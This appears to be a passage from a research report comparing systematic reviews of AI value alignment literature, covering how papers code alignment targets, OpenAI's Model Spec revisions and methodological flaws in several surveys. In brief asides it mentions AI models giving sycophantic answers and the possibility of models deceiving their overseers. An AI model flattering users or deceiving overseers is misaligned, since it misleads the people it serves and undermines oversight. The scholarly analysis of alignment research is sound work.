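Yao and colleagues put the formula under values, while Kirk and colleagues call it a mixed motive. They also classify individual papers differently. Yao and colleagues place both Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, and Sparrow, DeepMind's rule-based chatbot, at the level of values. Kirk and colleagues cite both among papers with practical motives. They also cite Constitutional AI as an example of mixed motives and of using "preferences" to mean principles of behaviour.

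These are some of the best-known papers of their period, so the coding rule could create or remove a trend. If a reviewer codes the formula as values, the number of papers counted under values rises from 2021 onwards. If the reviewer codes it as preferences or gives it its own category, the rise is smaller.

### Words, data and objectives

Kirk and colleagues provide moderate evidence that the vocabulary changed. The term "value alignment" is absent from the older papers they review but common enough in the newer ones to form one of two main groups. Yao and colleagues give examples of all three vocabularies, but most of the examples overlap in time.

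The evidence for a change in data is better. Few of the older papers asked people directly what they thought of a system's output. Researchers relied on substitutes, such as the sentiment or length of replies, or how closely a translation matched an existing human translation of a TED talk or European Parliament speech. In the newer papers, people compare, rate, comment on and edit outputs, and almost all the papers use crowdworkers for training or evaluation. Kirk and colleagues name this as one of two notable shifts in the field, along with the move from specialised systems to general-purpose assistants.

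More direct feedback is not a new target. A researcher who replaces reply length with user ratings may be measuring the same preference more accurately. The new data also came from few people. In Bai and colleagues' dataset, 20 workers supplied 80% of the feedback.

Constitutional AI then removed people from part of the process again. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the revisions. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices provide the preference labels for reinforcement learning. People still write the principles, but an AI system makes the comparisons that contractors made for InstructGPT.

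That procedure uses principles that express values and labels that record preferences, so it is a useful test of whether the objective changed. In the older papers, the objective was often a similarity score, a rule about features such as length, or the success or failure of a simulated user. In the newer ones, it is typically a reward model's prediction of which answer a rater would choose, so the objective has shifted to preferences rather than values.

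A handful of papers in the review by Kirk and colleagues reward a model using a classifier for morality, values or toxicity, which is the closest any paper in the review comes to an objective based on values. Those classifiers were trained on crowdworkers' labels, so they too predict particular people's judgments.

Yao and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion of algorithms. They write that the dominant training methods adjust models towards preferred behaviour without any explicit awareness of value principles. In their view, even Constitutional AI trains a model on examples chosen to fit the principles, not on the principles themselves. They leave direct training on values to future research. So neither survey shows that the training objective moved from preferences to values. Consistent with this, Smart and colleagues later found that more than four in five of the influential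 papers they scored rely on preferences.

### What developers have written since 2025

Both surveys date from 2023 and cover research papers. Developers have since published documents that describe how their models should behave, and these give a rough check on whether the trend continued. OpenAI first released its document, the Model Spec, in May 2024, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models adhere to such documents. OpenAI has revised it often, and its *Model Release Notes* list three updates between September and December 2025.

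The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is easiest to code as expressed intentions within fixed limits. A chain of command ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, which rank above users' instructions. The model should look past the literal wording of an instruction to the intent behind it. It may not pursue its own goals, and OpenAI specifically bars it from acting as an enforcer of law or morality.

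Values have a secondary role. When an instruction is ambiguous, the model should assume that the user has a weak preference for things like kindness, truth and human flourishing, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

In an OpenAI example similar to the smoker's case, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer starts on the plan, while the disapproved one asks the user to deal with ethical questions first. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

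On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five "underlying values": faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values include following intent and norms, although a keyword count would record the change in vocabulary as a move from instructions to values, like the one Yao and colleagues describe. OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent, the first of the five, "the foundation of this approach" in a passage quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and care includes following the relevant social and professional norms.

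Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He reports that OpenAI also cut back older sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and described this as removing style guidance. He thinks the cuts were a mistake. The changes also make the document harder to code, because it gained the heading "values" while losing some of the language that most resembled values.

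The new version is also more explicit about informed preferences. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. The model can raise these points, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has made. An assistant following this rule could remind the smoker that she wants to quit, but it would buy the carton if she still asked for it.

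But the reorganisation also gives instructions and values different roles. OpenAI says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Values therefore matter most in those situations, which become more common as people give AI agents longer tasks. A coder who allowed only one target per document would miss this difference in roles.

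*SpecEval* reported that in 2025 Anthropic described its Claude 4 models as trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and said it instilled traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness by training against a "constitution" of behavioural principles. By November 2026, Mowshowitz was contrasting OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. Of Gabriel's six targets, values fits these descriptions best, but only loosely, because a virtue is a trait of the system, not a standard for what it should do. A codebook for such documents would probably need a separate category for character.

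In one respect, documents like these are better than research papers for studying change over time. The Model Spec has a single publisher, dated versions and a public changelog, so a coder could compare the same passage across versions without worrying that the sample had changed. But the result would be a history of what one company wrote. OpenAI states in the 2025 version that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so even a careful coding of every version would not examine the training data or the objective.

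## Systematic reviews that group alignment papers by theme

Yao and colleagues started with three levels and assigned papers to them. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) instead used thematic analysis to draw their categories from the 172 papers they reviewed in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They wanted to find out what computer scientists mean by "value alignment" and propose a more precise definition.

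### From 734 search results to 85 papers

The researchers searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for papers in English published before 2024. The first search looked for phrases such as "value alignment", "alignment problem", "value-based reasoning" and "human preference" together with a term for AI. Those papers repeatedly referred to virtue ethics (moral theory centred on character), the social contract and systems of interacting agents, so the researchers ran two more searches for those topics.

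| Search | Date | Results | Kept after reading abstracts | Kept after checking full texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment and human preferences | 7 November 2023 | 535 | 162 | 90 |
| Virtue ethics and the social contract | 9 November 2023 | 138 | 46 | 31 |
| Value alignment in multi-agent systems | 2 February 2024 | 53 | not reported | 8 |

The columns add up to 726 results and 129 papers, but the body of the review gives 734 and 128. The differences are too small to affect the findings.

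The searches covered only papers that Scopus tags as computer science, because "value alignment" also matches many engineering and mathematics papers that have nothing to do with ethics. A paper with several tags could qualify if one of them was computer science, so the searches included some philosophy papers, mostly from journals that cover both fields, such as *Minds and Machines*. Other philosophy papers could enter only if a paper already in the set cited them. McKinlay and colleagues inspected 75 cited papers and added 44, which brought the total to 172.

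To be included, a paper had to discuss the challenge of getting people and autonomous systems to act in aligned ways. It also had to define value alignment at least "to some extent". Indirect definitions counted, so a paper that proposed a method for achieving alignment could qualify because the method implies what success would be.

The coder labelled the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 papers, then the full text of 85 that dealt with building, designing or modelling value-aligned systems, or with norms. This second stage excluded papers about governance, the moral status of AI or a single value such as fairness. One person did all the coding, so there was no second coder's work to compare it with.

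### Why the review cannot count missing definitions

McKinlay and colleagues report that definitions of value alignment are "diverse and often shallow". Some authors define it as coordinating the objective functions of a person and a machine, meaning the scores that each tries to maximise. Others state a broad goal but give little direction on how to reach it, and still others define alignment as a relation between norms and values. McKinlay and colleagues also found papers with no definition. They name three and warn that readers can't tell how the writers of such papers understand the problem.

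This is good evidence of variety, but it can't show how many alignment papers lack a definition, because the researchers removed papers without one before coding. Yet the 172 that remained include a paper by Siebert and colleagues, one of three the researchers criticise for having no definition. It presumably passed because it proposes a method for estimating which values matter most to people. The researchers therefore applied a looser standard for definitions when selecting papers than when criticising them. Measuring how many papers lack a definition requires a sample that includes such papers and a question about definitions in the codebook, as Smart and colleagues had.

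### Six themes, none of them a target

The coding produced six themes.

| Theme | What the passages discuss |
|---|---|
| Drivers and approaches | Why researchers work on value alignment and which disciplines they draw on |
| Challenges | How hard it is to express priorities and to turn ethical theories into software |
| Values | How values depend on context, change over time and combine across people |
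| Cognitive processes | How people and machines learn values and reason with them |
| Human-agent teaming | How people and machines share knowledge and model each other |
| Design and development | Who has a stake in a system and how to test whether it is aligned |

These themes describe what researchers write about, not what they want systems to align to. The review's main finding about targets, which it lists under "challenges", is that authors used values, goals and preferences interchangeably. McKinlay and colleagues suggest a way to separate them. A value is the most general, a goal is what someone pursues because of her values in a particular situation, and a preference ranks options based on both. The smoker might value her health, have the goal of quitting by summer, and prefer nicotine patches to gum. An assistant given only her preference can choose between patches and gum, but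 it has no basis for choosing something else if the shop has neither.

The researchers don't report how many papers mix the terms. Their method also makes some mixing likely, since they included "human preference" among their search phrases and accepted preferences as an expression of values when screening papers. The finding is still credible, because Gabriel made the same complaint in 2020 and Kirk and colleagues found both words used in several senses.

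McKinlay and colleagues also write that most of the papers they reviewed base their understanding of values on Schwartz's theory. They attribute this to the theory's supporting evidence and to its structure, which is easy to implement in software. This is surprising, because Smart and colleagues found that few papers on value alignment engaged with human values at all.

The difference probably comes from the samples. The Scopus search included "value-based reasoning", an approach in which a program chooses between actions based on the values each action promotes. Researchers who work this way need an explicit list of values, and Schwartz provides one. Smart and colleagues followed citations between influential alignment papers. Many of those papers cover training systems on preferences, which doesn't require such a list.

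The selection also affects two other findings. The review distinguishes technical work on getting a system to follow chosen values from normative work on what those values should be. It finds that normative work is rarer and mostly conceptual, while technical work concentrates on learning a reward from people. But a search limited to computer science would probably find less normative work in any case.

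The findings on moral theory have a similar problem. The papers mainly discuss consequentialism (judging acts by their effects), deontology (judging them by duties and rights) and virtue ethics. But about a quarter of the papers that came directly from the searches were included because the researchers had searched specifically for virtue ethics and the social contract. The review can therefore report what people say about virtue ethics, but not how often alignment researchers discuss it.

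Most papers considered alignment between only two agents, and they paid more attention to developers and users than to other groups. Gabriel and Ghazavi had noticed the same narrow focus in technical discussions. McKinlay and colleagues call the lack of attempts to align several utility functions "particularly egregious" because so many papers represent values with these functions.

They also found that about a quarter of the 172 papers cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence. Takeover avoidance, one of the three ideals Jha and colleagues describe, was therefore familiar in this literature, though authors may cite Bostrom without sharing his concerns.

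### Constant themes and changing targets

To check for trends, McKinlay and colleagues counted how many papers focused on each theme in each year. A paper counted towards a theme if at least 10% of its coded passages fell under it, so one paper could count towards several themes. The share of papers in each theme stayed broadly constant, and thresholds between 5% and 20% gave much the same result. The researchers conclude that the themes represent lasting problems in the field.

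The themes are too broad to test whether alignment targets moved from instructions to preferences to values, although this seems to contradict that account. A 2016 paper on the difficulty of stating preferences and a 2023 paper on the difficulty of stating values would both count under "challenges", so the target could change completely while the theme's share stayed the same.

The selection rules also made the shares more likely to stay constant. Every paper had to discuss the challenge of alignment, so that theme was guaranteed material every year. The coder also built the themes from all the years' papers together, so a topic that was popular for only a year or two would probably have ended up inside a broader theme.

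The searches stopped at the end of 2023, before much of the research on aligning large language models appeared. McKinlay and colleagues argue that newer papers still fit their themes, and cite some on combining different people's values and on adapting models to context, but they picked these examples and did not code them. They recommend repeating the review on later papers to compare the field before and after the spread of language models.

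### A definition of alignment as a process

McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, not as a property that a finished system either has or lacks. The process has two stages:

1. **Identification and operationalisation.** People express their values and reconcile them with other people's. The values then have to become something a system can act on in a particular context, such as a goal or a norm.
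2. **Calibration.** People and the system look for signs of misalignment and correct it, which may mean going back to the first stage.

For the smoker's shopping assistant, the first stage might produce the rule "remind her once that she wants to quit, then place the order". In the second stage, the assistant would check after a month whether she still wants that rule.

They prefer a process because values, or what values require, can change at very different speeds. A care robot may have to behave differently with a patient than with the patient's family, and switch as soon as it moves from one room to the next. If a social media user who wanted entertainment decides to protect her mental health, a recommender that keeps entertaining her becomes misaligned. Over centuries, societies change how they act on a value. People still value honour, for example, but many countries have outlawed the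 duels men once fought over it.

This definition reflects Großmann's point that anyone defining alignment has to say as of what date. But it describes how developers should look for a target, not which target they should choose. Suppose the assistant reminds the smoker about quitting, she insists, and it orders the carton. Two observers can agree that it followed the process but disagree about whether it was aligned, because one thinks it should serve her interests and the other thinks it should follow her intentions.

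The definition is also a proposal, not a summary of how researchers use the term. McKinlay and colleagues write that the papers they analysed neglected calibration, which is one of the two stages. A coder who applied their definition strictly would find that much of the value alignment literature covers only part of value alignment.

Unclear definitions also make it hard to test systems. McKinlay and colleagues found that most papers evaluate their methods with simulations or theoretical proofs, usually in scenarios the researchers made up or reused from their own earlier work. McKinlay and colleagues blame this partly on disagreement about what value alignment is, because researchers can't tell whether someone else's test suits their own interpretation. They found only two studies in which people examined or interacted with a system to assess alignment.

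In one simulation they discuss, an agent learns to throw a bag of rubbish towards a bin and not into another agent's path. Aiming for the bin is correct under almost any alignment target, so a system that passes could be following an instruction, a preference, a norm or a value. A test could tell these apart only in a case where they conflict, as they do when the smoker asks for cigarettes.

### Four hundred papers and a goal chosen in advance

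*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews a much larger set of papers. It is the earlier version of *Position*, the review whose definition of values differs slightly from Gabriel's. The review is "bidirectional" because it covers both aligning AI to people and what the researchers call aligning people to AI, which includes helping people understand, criticise and adapt to AI.

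The review started with 34,213 papers, mainly from January 2019 to January 2024, and used keywords in titles and abstracts to reduce them to 2,136. This filter was almost certainly stricter than the review's description, which says that one keyword was enough. The list includes "model", which would match most machine learning papers, yet only 6% got through. The researchers then kept 411 papers that might help to answer at least one of six questions, some about human values and others about how people evaluate AI systems or how to design interfaces for working with them. Thirteen researchers coded the papers, with two people on each paper.

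The review could therefore include papers that name no alignment target, for example a study of whether people trust a system's explanations. It left out work on games, robots and reinforcement learning without human interaction, including work with multiple agents. McKinlay and colleagues ran an extra search for multi-agent research, so the two reviews probably share few papers.

Shen and colleagues list six "prevailing alignment goals" in a table, with a definition and drawbacks for each. The goals are Gabriel's six targets, and the drawbacks are largely his objections. Two of the labels could confuse a coder. In the table, "desires" means informed preferences, although in ordinary English a smoker can desire a cigarette that she wouldn't want if she were fully informed. "Preferences" means only revealed preferences.

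The table doesn't show how many papers pursue each goal, although the word "prevailing" suggests a count. Shen and colleagues chose human values as the goal based on arguments by Gabriel and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They specify that these values should be "pluralistic", meaning those of the different people and groups AI affects, and observe that many papers refer to humans in general without saying which humans they mean.

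Because of that choice, the researchers coded each paper by the human values it studied, so work based on preferences could also appear under a value. For example, they list helpfulness under benevolence, even though InstructGPT learned it from contractors' rankings. The review therefore can't show how many papers aim at values rather than preferences.

The review also found that most papers specify human values through explicit feedback, such as ratings, rankings or written principles. Far fewer infer values from indirect signs, such as the options a user discards, or simulate the feedback. This fits Kirk and colleagues' evidence that researchers increasingly asked people directly about a system's output, though this review doesn't break its figures down by year. Research on language and machine learning relies mainly on numbers and text, while research on human-computer interaction also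 uses sketches, images and location data.

### Sixty-nine values, twenty-nine without a paper

To find out which values researchers had studied, Shen and colleagues tried to sort the values in the papers they reviewed into Schwartz's ten types of value. They merged different names for the same thing, such as capability and competence, and treated work on bias as work on fairness. They added two types, usability and human-likeness, for values that fit none of the ten. The resulting list has 69 values in 12 types.

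The researchers name an example paper for 40 of the 69 values. They mark nearly all of the other 29 as values that no paper in their collection examined.

| Type of value | Values listed | Without a paper | Examples without a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 9 | 0 | |
| Stimulation | 3 | 2 | Daring, an exciting life |
| Hedonism | 3 | 3 | Pleasure, enjoying life |
| Achievement | 6 | 1 | Ambition |
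| Power | 5 | 3 | Social power, social recognition |
| Security | 7 | 6 | Health, family security |
| Tradition | 6 | 4 | Respect for tradition, humility |
| Conformity | 4 | 2 | Obedience, honouring elders |
| Benevolence | 11 | 3 | Loyalty, meaning in life |
| Universalism | 9 | 5 | Protecting the environment, a world of beauty |
| Usability | 3 | 0 | |
| Human-likeness | 3 | 0 | |

Values with no matching paper are most common under security, hedonism and tradition. An assistant deciding what to do about a smoker's cigarettes might have to weigh her freedom against her health and her pleasure. Of these three values, only freedom is matched to a paper. The two added types have no gaps because the researchers created them from values they had already found in the papers.

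Some of the gaps may come from how the researchers labelled and selected papers. They mark health as unstudied, but elsewhere in the review they cite a study of mental health as an example of research on the group of values that includes security. They also excluded papers on art and design, which may help explain why they found nothing on beauty. The table gives only one example paper per value, so it doesn't show whether one paper mentions a value or a hundred papers study it.

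Shen and colleagues describe loyalty and environmental protection as important values that alignment research overlooks. They may be right, but an empty row alone doesn't show that a value is important. Social power also has an empty row, yet few people would want AI systems to pursue it, and Shen and colleagues say that seeking power may be undesirable in an AI system. Deciding which gaps to fill requires a moral argument about each value.

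The rows that do have papers are also hard to interpret. Under achievement, Shen and colleagues include accuracy, productivity and robustness, and write that most of the research covers general capability. Achievement in Schwartz's theory is something a person cares about, such as her own success, but here it can be a property of a model. A paper that only makes a model more accurate can therefore count as research on human values, although Jha and colleagues would place it under task reliability, an ideal they separate from moral and social standards.

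### A claim about philosophy without philosophy journals

The abstract of the 2024 review says that "ML- and philosophy-oriented alignment research" often treats alignment as static and running in one direction, from people to AI. Shen and colleagues list the places where they looked for papers:

- **Human-computer interaction:** the conferences CHI, CSCW, UIST and IUI
- **Language research:** ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and the related Findings series
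- **Machine learning:** ICLR and NeurIPS
- **Other:** arXiv, the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and related work that they came across

The list includes no philosophy journals or conferences. FAccT and AIES come closest, and the researchers used them to fill gaps in their framework. They cite the Wikipedia article on AI alignment, as consulted in May 2024, for the claim. They acknowledge in their limitations section that both the papers they reviewed and their own team come mainly from computing.

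The review by McKinlay and colleagues cites counterexamples to this claim. In a 2015 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Shannon Vallor warned that relying on machines could weaken people's moral skills, which is an effect of AI on people. In 2020, Ibo van de Poel discussed how AI systems can gain or lose values as they adapt, so he did not treat alignment as static. A handful of articles can't show what is typical of philosophy, so the claim could still be true, but they do show that philosophers were already writing about both topics the field supposedly neglects.

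The claim about machine learning has a better basis, since the review covers two of that field's main conferences. But the published counts group papers by topic, such as AI's effects on society, and don't show how many treat alignment as static.

The later version, *Position*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. Its abstract no longer mentions philosophy or singles out machine learning for criticism. The systematic review became a position paper, which argues that researchers should explicitly define alignment and account for how people and AI change each other. It still relies on just over 400 papers. The new format suits the work better, because a position paper can reasonably argue for values as the goal, and readers will not expect that choice to reflect a count.

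### Values in the Canadian public service

Public institutions, by contrast, often already have an official list of values. SSHRC's *Mapping AI value alignment practices* summarises a systematic review for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, led by Adegboyega Ojo at Carleton University. The review team used the federal code of values and ethics for public servants to guide its analysis. The code partly settles whom a system should answer to. A government chatbot that helps people stop smoking, for instance, would have to treat all users fairly, even if one of them preferred to jump the queue.

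The team found that authors commonly list openness, equity, fairness and accountability as necessary for responsible AI. They more often cite effectiveness, reliability and professionalism as practical reasons to adopt it. This resembles the split that Kirk and colleagues found between papers aimed at making text good for society and papers with practical aims.

Only a couple of articles listed sustainability, which is consistent with the empty row for environmental protection in the review by Shen and colleagues. But both teams could have missed relevant work, because researchers who study AI's electricity use may not describe it as a question of alignment or values.

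The summary omits how many papers the team read, which databases they searched and which years they covered. Readers therefore can't check its claims about frequency, including that organisational and institutional barriers are the most common obstacle to value alignment.

SSHRC reports that surveys and methods for combining preferences are the most common tools for identifying shared public values. The experts in the reviewed literature instead recommend bringing people together to discuss trade-offs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that the people affected by a system should negotiate its standards. Discussion lets people hear other views and change their minds, whereas a survey records the preferences they already have.

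## A scoring of 94 influential papers for their theory of value

Unlike McKinlay and colleagues, Smart and colleagues included papers that lacked a definition. They scored each paper on whether it defines or describes values, and about four in five did neither. They also tried to work out what theory of human values the papers imply, using contrasts from philosophy, sociology and anthropology.

### Four papers and the work that cites them

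They began with four papers that they consider canonical, each with more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar:

- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano and colleagues (2017)
- *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell and colleagues (2021), the source of "helpful, honest and harmless"
- *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai and colleagues (2022)
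- the InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues

They used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to download 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four and met a criterion based on the term "value alignment". They sorted the papers by number of citations, which they call a weak proxy for quality and impact, discarded those that used the term only in passing, and kept 94.

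Smart and colleagues say they chose the sample size partly to fit their resources, since looking up citation counts and reading papers closely both take a long time. The sample size therefore doesn't imply that only one in six of the 576 papers was about value alignment.

Two of five annotators, all co-authors of the study, read each paper and filled in a form. They discussed many of their disagreements but did not settle all of them. They also copied out non-mathematical passages about human values.

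### Monism, pluralism, thin and thick

Most of the form's 13 questions are easy to understand, such as whether values can be measured or whether they change over time, but two rely on distinctions from other fields.

Monists about value believe that only one thing is ultimately valuable. Many utilitarians, for example, think that this is happiness, and that friendship and knowledge matter only because they contribute to it. Pluralists believe in several ultimate values that don't reduce to each other or to anything more basic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out, almost everyone accepts that many different things have value, so a long list of values doesn't make its author a pluralist. A monist can think that everything on the list is valuable for the same reason.

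Suppose the smoker from the earlier examples quits for her health and misses the pleasure of smoking. A monist could say she gave up some happiness to gain more. Many pluralists would say she lost something that better health does not replace, which explains how she can be right to quit and still reasonably regret it.

Smart and colleagues define pluralism in much the same way, as the view that value has several dimensions that can't be reduced to one. But they also write that pluralism recognises that values vary between societies, which is a separate claim. Two societies could have different values and both be monist, if one cared only about pleasure and the other only about honour. And the smoker can be torn between health and pleasure even if nobody disagrees with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cautions that pluralism doesn't imply that all value systems are equally true.

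Much of the recent work on "pluralistic" alignment tries to accommodate people who disagree, and an annotator could reasonably give such a paper either code. The double meaning may be one reason the annotators agreed on this question only about 54% of the time.

The other distinction is between thin and thick accounts of values, which Smart and colleagues adapted from anthropology. A thin account is purely instrumental and calculative, while a thick one describes what a value means to people in their social setting. A thin account of the smoker might be that she weights health at 0.7 and pleasure at 0.3. A thick account might be that she wants to quit because her father died of lung cancer, but the cigarette break is the only time her colleagues talk to her.

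### The results

| What the annotators looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A definition or description of values | 79% of papers have neither |
| Whether values are measurable | 90% treat them as measurable |
| Values as revealed preferences or as prescribed principles | 82% preferences, 9% principles |
| Utility maximisation as an approach to alignment | 87% use it |
| Which people's values the system should follow | 91% name no specific group |
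| Thin or thick account of values | 66% thin, 3% thick |
| Static or dynamic values | 53% static |

Utility maximisation here means training a system to get the highest expected score on a measure of how good its output is. The score usually comes from a person or another language model judging which of two answers is better. Smart and colleagues worry about the growing use of models as judges, which they call "alignment without humans". They found researchers who justify it by saying that people are expensive, slow or unreliable sources of information about their own preferences.

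In some of the quoted passages, authors switch freely between values and preferences. Zhou and colleagues (2024) write that "different humans have different values", and that nobody can train a new model from scratch for each individual's preference. The preferences that Zhong and colleagues (2024) want to optimise for include concise, humorous, philosophical and sycophantic answers. A user may well prefer a sycophantic answer, but few people would list sycophancy among their values. One exception is Xu and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on Chinese laws and texts about morality, so readers can at least see which standards they had in mind.

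The finding that 79% of papers neither define nor describe values deserves more confidence than the others. Smart and colleagues discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which should have raised the share with a definition. They also accepted a description in place of a definition, which made the standard easy to meet.

But their filter was not very strict. The sample includes two papers about training methods, *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, by Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), and *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, by Zeng and colleagues (2024). An engineer doesn't need a theory of what is good to decide what to do when a rater considers two answers equally good. The 79% therefore mixes papers that needed a definition with papers that arguably didn't.

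### An error in the count of raters

Two of the published figures are inconsistent. Smart and colleagues write that only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who rated answers, but also that 77% of the papers that used human raters did not state the number. The second figure implies that 23% of those papers did state it, which would be at most about 22 papers, even if all 94 had used human raters.

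The most likely explanation is that the percentage counts annotators' answers, not papers. Smart and colleagues describe their charts as summaries of answers "aggregated across all raters", meaning the annotators. Two annotators for each of 94 papers would give 188 answers, and 23% of those is about 43. Twenty-nine papers could produce 43 answers if both annotators found a number in 14 papers and only one did in the other 15. But this explanation requires the 77% to cover the whole sample, and in the text it applies only to papers with human raters.

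Of the 94 papers, 29 (31%) said how many human raters they used. The number was usually below 100, though one project had about 13,000. These figures don't show how often researchers who used human raters failed to say how many, because the 94 include papers that used none. If only 50 papers used human raters, a majority of those gave a number.

### Three quotations in context

Smart and colleagues conclude from the 91% figure that researchers take for granted that values are universal. They quote three papers as examples, but the quotations read differently in context.

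*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes its approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" and says it would work for any user's preferences and any legal or social system, as long as people supply enough feedback. Immediately before this, the paper lists questions it will not consider, including whose preferences a system should follow and how to combine different users' preferences. Immediately after, it calls these questions obviously important but outside its scope, which is limited to one system and one user.

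Leike and colleagues postponed the question of whose values count, which is different from assuming that everyone has the same values. A truly agnostic approach could serve a Catholic hospital and a casino equally well. Their claim that enough feedback would work for any ethical framework is weaker. Someone who thinks moral questions require discussion, for example, might deny that any number of ratings can replace it.

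Another quotation, "No need to solve human values," comes from an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and the quotation is one of several assumptions behind a possible plan for aligning superhuman systems. Another assumption is that the underlying models aren't already deceiving anyone. The plan is to align a superhuman AI researcher just well enough to avoid catastrophe before anyone has settled "hard philosophical questions" about values. It assumes those questions can be left for later and contains no theory of what human values are. It belongs with what the report has called takeover avoidance.

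These two passages are much better evidence for another complaint by Smart and colleagues, that alignment researchers keep leaving fundamental questions about values to others. If every paper on training methods leaves open whose preferences to use, whoever hires the raters settles that question in practice.

The third quotation is Ouyang and colleagues' admission, mentioned earlier, that they aligned their model to a specific group. Smart and colleagues fairly present the paper as one that faces the difficulty. Its discussion of the issue is unusually detailed. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the researchers answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI picked those customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees.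 Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

The InstructGPT paper would belong with the 82% that rely on preferences, since it trains a model on rankings. Yet it explicitly declines to call those rankings human values. The rubric question is whether a paper regards values as revealed preferences or prescribed principles, and the InstructGPT paper does neither.

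### How much the sample and the rubric decided

All four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or training assistants with human feedback. Researchers who cite them usually work on the same methods, so the sample probably overstates how common preferences are in alignment papers. Smart and colleagues also followed citations in only one direction, from the four papers to later work, so a paper on social norms or moral reasoning could enter the sample only if it cited some of this research on human feedback.

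The same applies to utility maximisation. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that it is inherent in RLHF and in training with a reward model, so they call the 87% figure "not surprising".

They wanted to describe the dominant approach, which these four papers did much to define, so it was reasonable to start with the most influential papers. But the result describes research that builds on human feedback, while the paper's title and conclusion refer to AI alignment as a whole. A sample that also started from Gabriel's 2020 article and a few papers on machine ethics would show how far the pattern extends beyond that research.

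The rubric also favoured the conclusion. Smart and colleagues name the critique of preferentism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* as one of their starting points, and several of their questions test for the assumptions criticised there. Basing a codebook on a theory is reasonable, since the papers could still have failed to fit it, but the question about preferences offers only one alternative, principles. An annotator scoring a paper that aims at users' intentions, as Leike and colleagues do, had to choose between a poorly fitting answer and "not applicable". This probably increased the share for preferences, because papers about intentions often use preference data.

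A more serious problem is the step from method to belief. Smart and colleagues argue that adopting preference optimisation "necessarily requires a commitment" to certain beliefs about human values: at a minimum, that values are individual, rational, monist, static and abstract, and that they work like utility functions. This is too strong. Leike and colleagues show why in an argument that they use for another purpose. Take every possible sequence of events in which a system behaves acceptably, and call this set *H*. If *H* isn't empty, there is a reward function whose best policy keeps to acceptable behaviour. For example, a reward could depend only on whether the history *h* belongs to the set:

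$$r(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Someone who believes that lying is always wrong could leave every history that contains a lie out of *H*. The system would still maximise a score, but that score would encode a strict duty not to lie. Maximising a reward is therefore compatible with very different theories of value. In practice, though, crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers may not produce such a reward.

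Some researchers learn from preferences without treating value as a single thing. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a set of separate values, $V = \{v_1, ..., v_m\}$. Each value has its own function, which ranks the options by how well they promote it. If the options are routes to a destination, one route might rank higher for speed and another for safety. An agent's value system then combines these rankings according to how much each value matters to the agent. Smart and colleagues associate this kind of training method with monism, but here the values stay separate until their rankings are combined.

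The study's own sample contains a similar case. Poddar and colleagues (2024) train models on human feedback but reject the theory that supposedly comes with that method. They write that preferences "are not derived from a single utility function" and also depend on a user's hidden context.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, describes the usual view as holding that preferences are concrete manifestations of values and that a machine aligned with preferences is also aligned with values. An author could accept the first claim and reject the second. A woman's choice of a low-tar cigarette may reveal something about how she values her health, but a system that learned only to recommend low-tar cigarettes would have missed most of how she values it. An author who uses preferences as imperfect evidence in this way would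 still count towards the 82%.

Even authors who believe that value consists in satisfying preferences are not clearly monists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simplest version of this view is monist, because only one thing, being desired, makes anything valuable. But this version is implausible, since people desire things that are bad for them. If a theory counts only some desires, such as informed ones, something other than desire helps determine what is valuable, and the theory may be pluralist.

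A weaker version of Smart and colleagues' argument still holds. A model trained on rankings learns from the rankings, whatever its developers believe about ethics. If those rankings come from anonymous individuals who choose between two answers without giving reasons, the model is unlikely to learn a thick understanding of anyone's values. This claim is about what the training data can teach a system, so it doesn't require attributing economic beliefs to anyone.

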